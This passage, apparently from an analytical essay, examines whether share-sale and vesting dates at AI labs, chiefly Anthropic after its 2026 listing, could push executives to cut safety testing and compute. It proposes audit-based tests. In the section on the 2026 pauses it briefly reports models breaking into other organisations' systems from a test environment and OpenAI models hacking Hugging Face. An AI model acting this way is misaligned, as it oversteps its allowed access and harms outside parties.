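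The researcher with 20,000 vested units could therefore sell 2,000 on the first day, worth $166,000 at the offering price, and 7,000 more early in 2027. This assumes the percentages apply to her vested units and ignores tax. She would need a trading plan to sell the other 11,000.

If 316 million shares is a tenth of what non-founder staff, former staff and directors hold, they hold about 3.2 billion, worth around $260 billion at the offering price. The 35 percent of their shares released after the 2026 results would then be about 1.1 billion of the 1.7 billion released at that time, and the rest would belong to investors. Mint's account does not mention the four releases between December and February, which may be for former staff and investors.

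Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, says staff can set up a trading plan only during a five-day window around each quarterly report. Many employees must then wait 60 days before the first trade, twice the SEC's minimum for ordinary staff. If the researcher adopts a plan on 4 May 2027, just after the first-quarter results, her first sale can take place in early July, several weeks before the next results. She can't bring the sale forward if she learns in June that a new model has failed its tests.

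Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* reports that listed companies typically require preset plans only from top executives and some finance and legal staff. Greenip said companies rarely extend the requirement to almost everyone. She thought doing so would let Anthropic's executives talk more openly with staff about sensitive matters, since nobody could trade on what they heard.

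The rule stops people from choosing a sale date after they learn something, but it doesn't remove the incentive Stein described, which depends on knowing that a sale is coming. Someone with a sale fixed for July still wants a high price in July, and an executive with influence over announcements, which most researchers lack, could release good news in June.

### Terms for the founders

Anthropic's seven co-founders sold shares in the offering. Existing holders sold 23,648,646 shares, which divides exactly into 3,378,378 for each founder, or $280 million at $83 a share. Business Today puts each founder's sale at roughly $260 million and remaining stake at more than $18 billion, apparently using the lower prices the company first proposed.

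Each founder sold about 1.4 percent of their holding. Under the threshold rule, a founder would have gained from a cut in long-term spending before the offering only if the cut raised the price by about 70 times as much as it lowered the later value of the shares.

Most of the rest stays locked until two trading days after the results for the third quarter of 2027, or until 18 November 2027 if that comes sooner. But founders may transfer up to 29 percent of their covered holdings after the first-quarter results, or from 17 May 2027 at the latest. If a founder sold all of that at once, the ratio in the threshold rule would drop from about 70 to about 2.4. With stakes this large, most founders would probably sell less. Even so, the first-quarter results in spring 2027 will matter more to the founders' personal wealth than any earlier results.

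Founders of other companies often keep shares to preserve their votes, but Anthropic's founders have much less reason to do so. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, however many ordinary shares they own. The special share has no financial value of its own, and the founders lose little voting power when they sell ordinary shares.

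They do not choose most of the board, though. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic says that the trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they have no vesting or sale dates of their own. The filing does not show that the directors they elect also lack a financial stake, and Anthropic's non-founder directors are among the people who could sell shares on the first day.

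Directors, officers and most other holders accepted a 180-day lock-up, and the founders and certain large shareholders accepted 365 days, according to Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering*. However, staged releases let many people sell some of their shares much sooner.

### SpaceX, Google and Meta

SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $135 a share, and none of its existing shareholders sold in the offering. Most of them can sell in stages, after earnings reports and on fixed dates, much like Anthropic's shareholders. Musk must hold his whole stake for 366 days with no early release, a stricter rule than Anthropic's founders face. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reports that the first release more than doubled the number of SpaceX shares the public could trade, and that another 12.9 billion are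 due by the middle of 2027. If xAI's staff received SpaceX equity in the merger, they can presumably sell in the same stages as most shareholders.

Google and Meta have listed shares, so their AI staff do not need a listing or a tender offer to sell. If these companies follow the usual practice, a researcher whose units vest between earnings reports waits at most a few weeks for a trading window. Among AI lab staff, their position is closest to that of the chief executives in the vesting studies. No company document found so far gives the vesting schedule of AI researchers at either company.

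### How uneven vesting is

The panel study could detect an effect only because the amount of equity that vests varies from quarter to quarter. We can compare this variation across vesting schedules using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the quarterly amount divided by its average. It is zero when the same amount vests every quarter.

A four-year grant of 40,000 units vests an average of 2,500 a quarter over 16 quarters. With a one-year cliff, nothing vests in the first three quarters, 10,000 units vest in the fourth and 2,500 vest in each of the other 12. In multiples of 2,500, vesting in the fourth quarter is three above the average and vesting in each of the first three is one below it. The squared differences sum to 12, and dividing by 16 gives a variance of 0.75 and a coefficient of variation of 0.87. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

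| Schedule for 40,000 units over four years | Most units vesting in one quarter | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter, no cliff | 2,500 | 0 |
| Every quarter after a six-month cliff | 5,000 | 0.35 |
| Every quarter after a one-year cliff | 10,000 | 0.87 |
| Once a year | 10,000 | 1.73 |
| Every quarter, but the company lists after two years | 20,000 | 1.87 |

For the chief executives in the panel, the coefficient of variation was about 2.9, since the standard deviation was $2.3 million and the average $785,000. This overstates how unevenly any one executive's equity vests, because it also reflects differences in grant size between executives. An executive with a single grant that vests once a year, whose coefficient is 1.73, is a fairer comparison. An employee with a one-year cliff has about half as much variation as that executive, nearly all of it in the first year.

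Refresh grants reduce the variation further. With the yearly grants of 16,000 units from the earlier example, the employee's coefficient for the first 16 quarters falls from 0.87 to 0.61. After her original grant runs out, the coefficient falls to zero if the refresh grants stay the same size.

To see why, call the size of each refresh grant *R*. One grant vests at *R*/16 a quarter, and in any quarter she has four of them vesting, so *R*/4 vests in total. Just after a new grant she has all of that one still to come, three-quarters of the previous one, half of the one before and a quarter of the oldest:

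*R* + ¾*R* + ½*R* + ¼*R* = 2.5*R*

A tenth of her unvested equity therefore vests in the next quarter. By the fourth quarter after the grant, when less remains unvested, the share is a seventh. For the average executive in the panel, no equity vested in most quarters, and 27 percent of the unvested total vested in a quarter when any did.

A listing condition has the opposite effect, because the units from every quarter before the company lists accumulate and vest together. Someone with two years' service has half of the original grant vest on one day, and someone with three years has three-quarters. Everyone's accumulated units also vest on the same day. Cliffs, by contrast, fall on the anniversaries of people's start dates, so at a lab that hires throughout the year only a few staff reach one in any week. Anthropic's listing released the accumulated units of all its longer-serving RSU holders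 on 18 November 2026. This can happen only once, and units granted after the listing have no such condition to meet.

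## What the evidence predicts for safety spending at AI labs

A sale date can reduce safety spending only if someone who expects to sell also has a say in the lab's budget. Most staff expect to sell, but it is founders and senior executives who have a say in the budget. They also decide when a model is ready for release and how much computing power a safety team gets. The predictions below apply findings about chief executives of ordinary companies to lab founders and executives, an inference that no study has tested.

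### Cliffs

A one-year cliff applies to new hires, who rarely set budgets, so the evidence predicts no fall in safety spending around cliffs. Departures could still matter if a lab builds a safety team quickly and everyone reaches the cliff in the same month. Suppose 20 people joined together and 1 percent would normally resign in any month. If resignations rose as much as Gong and colleagues found after vesting dates, the team would lose an extra 0.2 to 0.5 people on average, which might delay one project.

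A cliff may have more effect on what new staff are willing to report. An employee dismissed before her cliff loses all her equity, so she has a reason to keep quiet about a skipped safety test until she reaches it. OpenAI weakened that reason when it dropped its cliff. If equity does discourage complaints, new staff at OpenAI should now raise concerns earlier in their first year, but outsiders can't test this because they can't count internal complaints.

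### Steady vesting with refresh grants

Once refresh grants overlap, about the same amount of equity vests every quarter. The incentive to raise the share price is then about the same in every quarter, so the evidence predicts no calendar pattern in safety spending. Some pressure to cut it could remain all year.

A research director might receive a refresh grant every year, sell her shares as they vest and own no other equity. Just after a new grant, she would expect to sell about a tenth of her holding in the next quarter. Under the threshold rule, she would gain from a cut only if it raised the share price at least nine times as much as it lowered the later value of her shares. If the higher price lasted a full year, she would sell about 40 percent of her holding at that price, and the required ratio would fall to 1.5.

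The next refresh grant may offset this. If the lab sets grants in dollars and converts them into units at the current share price, a director who has pushed the price up by 5 percent receives about 5 percent fewer units. When the price falls back, she has lost about as much on the grant as she gained on the shares she sold, provided the sale and the grant were of similar size and close together. A director who plans to leave will get no further grant, so the pressure should be strongest on people near the end of their time at the lab. Marinovic and Varas's model has a similar feature.

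If a lab's equity vests smoothly, any pressure it puts on safety spending would be constant. Spending might then show no dips even if equity was holding it down, and a study that compares quarters could not detect the effect.

### Listings and sale windows

Anthropic's listing condition and lock-up make large numbers of shares available on particular dates, just after the company publishes results, so pressure to cut long-term investment should build in the quarter those results cover. By this reasoning, it should be strongest in the first quarter of 2027, whose results will release up to 3 billion shares, and weakest in the second quarter, whose results will release up to 562 million.

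But the total matters less than how much the decision-makers can sell. If the founders decide how to divide computing power, safety work should dip in the first and third quarters of 2027, before their sale windows. If executives below them decide, it should dip in late 2026, before the window in which those executives can sell 35 percent of their shares.

Other releases fall on fixed dates between results. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article for German investors, lists them as 15 December 2026 and 5 January, 19 January and 2 February 2027, with 303 million shares released on each of the first two dates and 353 million on each of the last two. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026), the December release is for investors who own less than 0.5 percent of the company. These investors don't run the lab, so its executives have little reason to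 cut anything because of that date.

OpenAI is still private, so any pressure to cut safety spending there should build before a funding round or share sale rather than at the end of a quarter. At Google and Meta, staff can sell shares after every set of results, but the safety research budget is probably too small for a cut to show in the parent company's profit.

| Feature | Who could act on it | Prediction |
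|---|---|---|
| One-year cliff | New hires | No change in safety budgets |
| Quarterly vesting with refresh grants | Research directors and executives | No calendar pattern, perhaps a steady pressure |
| Listing condition | Executives and founders | Pressure once, before the listing |
| Sale windows after results | Executives and founders who will sell | Less safety work in the quarter before, some recovery afterward |
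| Arranged sales at a private lab | Executives | Pressure before the price is set |
| Trading windows at a large parent company | Executives of the parent | Little effect, because the budget is small |

### Do labs resemble the companies in the studies?

In the panel study, vesting had almost no effect on investment at younger companies and at those with several large shareholders. Anthropic fits both descriptions, since it first raised outside money in 2021 and its major investors include Google and Amazon. But both facts are weaker evidence than they seem that vesting won't affect its safety spending.

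Google and Amazon receive Anthropic shares that carry no vote while they hold them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, thezvi, so they can do less than other large shareholders to protect long-term investment. They also sell Anthropic computing power, so they gain as suppliers as well as investors when the lab grows fast. The Indian Express (2026) puts Anthropic's minimum commitments at $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon.

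Even an attentive shareholder with a vote would protect only spending that benefits shareholders. If a lab tested an AI system too little and it caused a disaster, much of the harm might fall on people with no connection to the company, as in the example of the exploding factory. The panel study measured R&D and capital expenditure, whose benefits mostly go to the owners. Its finding on large shareholders may therefore apply to safety work that customers pay for, such as making a model reliable, but not to work on rare catastrophes.

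The effect of vesting may, however, be larger at bigger companies. It grew with company size in one of the panel study's tests, though another test was inconclusive. At the offering price, Anthropic's shares were worth $1.1 trillion, about 1,300 times the value of the median company in that sample, so no one can extend the trend to Anthropic with any confidence.

Two other features of Anthropic should reduce the pressure. Its founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, so they need not fear the kind of takeover bid that forces the manager in Stein's model to sell. Research on workplace safety also found higher injury rates at firms that were short of cash, and Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before it had sold any shares to the public.

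These comparisons suggest a small effect if a lab's aim in cutting safety work is to raise its profit, but a lab may have a different aim.

### Growth as the short-term target

Stein argued that a young company's losses tell investors little about its future, so its managers gain little by reducing them. Investors in an AI lab can learn much more from its revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the second. Its revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, and Mowshowitz's newsletter describes the 45 percent increase as poor growth. According to the newsletter, the estimate of Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent on the news, even though people already knew the company had had a difficult few months.

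Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, The Indian Express reports. Customers who pay by usage provided about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. An executive who wanted a better price in the next sale window would therefore try to serve more customers or release a model sooner. Either could take resources from safety without reducing safety spending in dollars.

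The dollar figure would barely change because the lab has already promised to pay for its computing power. About 80 percent of Anthropic's commitments in the draft prospectus could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. Cancelling a safety experiment in January would save almost no money, but it would free the chips for other work. Anthropic expects the supply of computing power to limit its growth more than demand does, so it could probably sell that chip time to customers.

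A rough calculation shows how much revenue a lab could gain by moving computing power from safety research to customers. Suppose the lab splits its computing power equally between research and serving customers, and gives safety 6 percent of the research half. Safety research then uses 6 percent as much computing power as serving customers does. Moving a tenth of it to customers would raise revenue by 0.6 percent, or about $100 million at Anthropic's third-quarter level. Anthropic has not said how it splits its computing power, so the equal split is only for illustration. If research gets more than half, moving the same share of safety's computing power would bring in more.

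An executive may gain more by taking a week from safety testing than by taking a tenth of the safety researchers' chips. Revenue that grows 45 percent a quarter grows about 2.9 percent a week. If all of that growth came from new models, and every release came a week earlier, revenue over the next quarter would be 2.9 percent higher, or about $490 million. This is an upper limit, because some growth comes from new data centers and from customers who are still learning to use existing models. Even at a third of that amount, the executive would gain more from shortening testing than from taking the chips.

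According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledges that letting AI systems build their successors could make its models develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. A window for selling shares would add to that time pressure.

A lab also loses revenue when it turns customers away for safety reasons. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them. If investigations took a few weeks longer before a results date, revenue would be higher, and the accounts would not show why. Some of the violations are purely commercial, so only part of this money depends on enforcing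 safety rules.

Profit may still matter, and may come to matter more. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion before stock-based pay and some noncash donations. If investors start to judge the company on the adjusted figure, cutting spending will become more attractive. For now, the evidence suggests looking for lost testing time and computing power before looking for a smaller budget.

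### What labs disclose

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure for the computing power it gives to safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the allocation of computing power as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company plans to report these measures regularly.

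During the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research computing for safety work. The share was about 12 percent for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and evaluation tests what a model can and will do.

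The company calls its figures conservative because, when computing power advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that power as capability work (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The figures also leave out people. Some safety research needs a great deal of expert time and few chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). A team of 50 people reading model transcripts could be a large safety effort and barely affect the figures.

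One week of data can't show a trend, and safety's share of research computing depends heavily on what else the lab is doing. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research computing, 6 of them for safety. If it starts a training run that adds 20 units, safety's share falls from 6 to 5 percent, although the safety team still has its 6 units.

No comparable figure has been found so far for OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic says that other labs could publish the same measures but that no standard method exists, so two labs' percentages might not measure the same thing.

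Anthropic has not published a budget in dollars either. Its draft prospectus did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research, The Indian Express reports. In the draft, Anthropic said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. This is unusually direct support for one step in the argument, because it means that safety work loses resources when model development gains them. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), an amendment of 2 November filled in most of the missing financial information. No account found so far of the later versions mentions a safety budget.

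Publishing the safety share could change what executives do. In Bebchuk and Stole's model, managers overspend on what investors can see. If customers, regulators and investors follow the safety percentage, executives have a reason to keep it from falling before a sale window, even while they shorten testing or move safety staff to a product. They could also relabel work. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably might count as alignment or as product development, depending on who classifies it.

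Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing*, try to write a definition that companies would struggle to get around. They would rather misclassify harmless work as capability work than let capability work pass as something else. Under such a rule, the safety share would be lower than under a generous definition, but executives would find it harder to inflate.

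### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some training on safety grounds while preparing to go public, though a simple reading of the vesting studies would suggest the opposite. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month because it wanted stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

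Anthropic also suspended some security evaluations before release and paused riskier parts of its training after four of its models got into other organisations' computer systems. The models were in a testing environment, run with a partner, that mistakenly had internet access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic told investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

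The pauses show that executives who are about to sell shares will sometimes accept an expensive delay. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts cuts in work that is barely worth doing. Once a lab's models have broken into other companies' systems, carrying on as before could do the lab lasting damage, and an executive with a large stake would bear some of it. The same executive might still drop a marginal evaluation that nobody outside the lab knew about.

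Anthropic's month-long delay also protected the company's own property. If someone stole the weights of its best model, a competitor might be able to offer the same product, so shareholders had as much reason as the public to want better security.

Pauses are also easy to see, unlike most safety work. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause days after it filed confidentially for a listing at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Outside observers linked the company's safety advocacy to its pitch to investors. Their suspicion is hard to test, because sincere executives at a fast-growing lab might also have done both in the same month.

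The direction of cause is also uncertain. A company can postpone its listing but not a vesting date, and OpenAI reportedly postponed its listing to deal with safety concerns. If safety problems delay the sale, a pause before a listing is weak evidence of how a fixed sale date would affect safety. We also cannot know how long either lab would have paused without a planned listing. Anthropic's delay of just over a month might have lasted three months, or it might have been the same length.

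Evidence for the opposite view has the same weakness. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) points out that the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month, but does not claim that one caused the other. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that such promises no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. Competition alone could explain the change. A study of sale dates would miss its effect, because competition would put pressure on safety in every quarter, regardless of when shares are sold.

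Some staff have asked for a slower pace, though many presumably own equity that gains from growth. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to pace the automation of AI development, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. But if every lab slows down, each one loses little ground to the others. Slowing down alone would cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not do it.

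Anthropic has paid for safety on its own in other ways. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic with a list that included delaying the release of a model called Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost the company a lot, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. The choices are evidence about how much Anthropic cares about safety on average, but a lab could care a great deal and still do a little less on safety in the quarter before its executives sell shares.

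### How to test the prediction

A test would need to follow safety work at a lab over time, in much more detail than one week in July allows. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose records that would nearly provide this detail, although they are meant to verify an industry slowdown. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, the user and the type of work. It would sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, which would make it harder to pass off capabilities work as something else.

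Their categories are too coarse for this purpose, because research that doesn't improve capabilities includes more than safety. The log would need a separate label for safety, and researchers would need chip-hours as well as percentages, because a large training run can lower safety's share of compute even when safety research gets as many chip-hours as before.

A test should cover resources other than computing power. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures for labs, including how researchers divide their time. The test should also include the number of days safety staff have with each finished model before release, and the time the lab takes to ban a customer who breaks the rules. If growth is the target, these measures should change first.

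The events to study are the share releases under Anthropic's lock-up that follow the results for the last quarter of 2026 and the first three quarters of 2027. Researchers would state in advance which of these four quarters should have the least safety work, then compare that prediction with the work done. The December release for small investors would serve as a check. If testing time also fell before that date, executives' share sales would not be the reason, and another cause, such as a general wish to support the share price, would be more likely.

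These dates are a better test than the listing itself, because Anthropic has committed to them by contract and can't move them when a model misbehaves. But they are worse than ordinary vesting dates in one respect. Anthropic and its underwriters agreed on them only weeks or months ahead, when the company had probably planned its 2027 releases. If it arranged for shares to become available soon after a big release, the rush before that release would look like an effect of the sale date.

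The expected effect is also small. An 11 percent fall, the panel study's main estimate, would lower Anthropic's safety share from 6 percent to about 5.3 percent. The training run in the earlier example changed the share by more than that.

Measurement error could hide the effect entirely. Dean and Larsen think that thorough auditing could limit error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. If that means 6 percent of a lab's total computing power, the error could exceed all the computing power that Anthropic reported using for safety research.

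The small number of labs is harder to fix. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total computing power of five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI). If researchers compared Anthropic with the other four in the quarter before a large release of shares, Anthropic would have the largest fall in safety work one time in five even if sale dates had no effect.

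Using more quarters helps a little. With no effect and no trend over time, the four quarters would fall into exactly the predicted order one time in 24, but safety work at a fast-growing lab almost certainly has a trend. Following all five labs for four years would give 80 quarterly observations, compared with 26,724 in the panel study. Even if every observation were independent, the estimate would be about 18 times less precise.

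A better design might compare teams inside one lab, where some leaders have scheduled large share sales for a given month and others have not. The lab has records of their sale dates and their use of chips and staff, so it could check whether leaders with a sale coming delay safety work more than the others do. Because the teams have the same models and competitors, this would remove the influence of anything that affects the whole company. But it would test only decisions that team leaders make, and a single team can hardly move the share price.

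To do any of this, researchers would need access to a lab's confidential records. Anthropic says it will embed independent evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor measures like its computing figures. The evaluators could write down a prediction before each sale window opens and publish the result afterward. The quarter before the first large window ends on 31 December 2026, and its only public baseline is the week in July.
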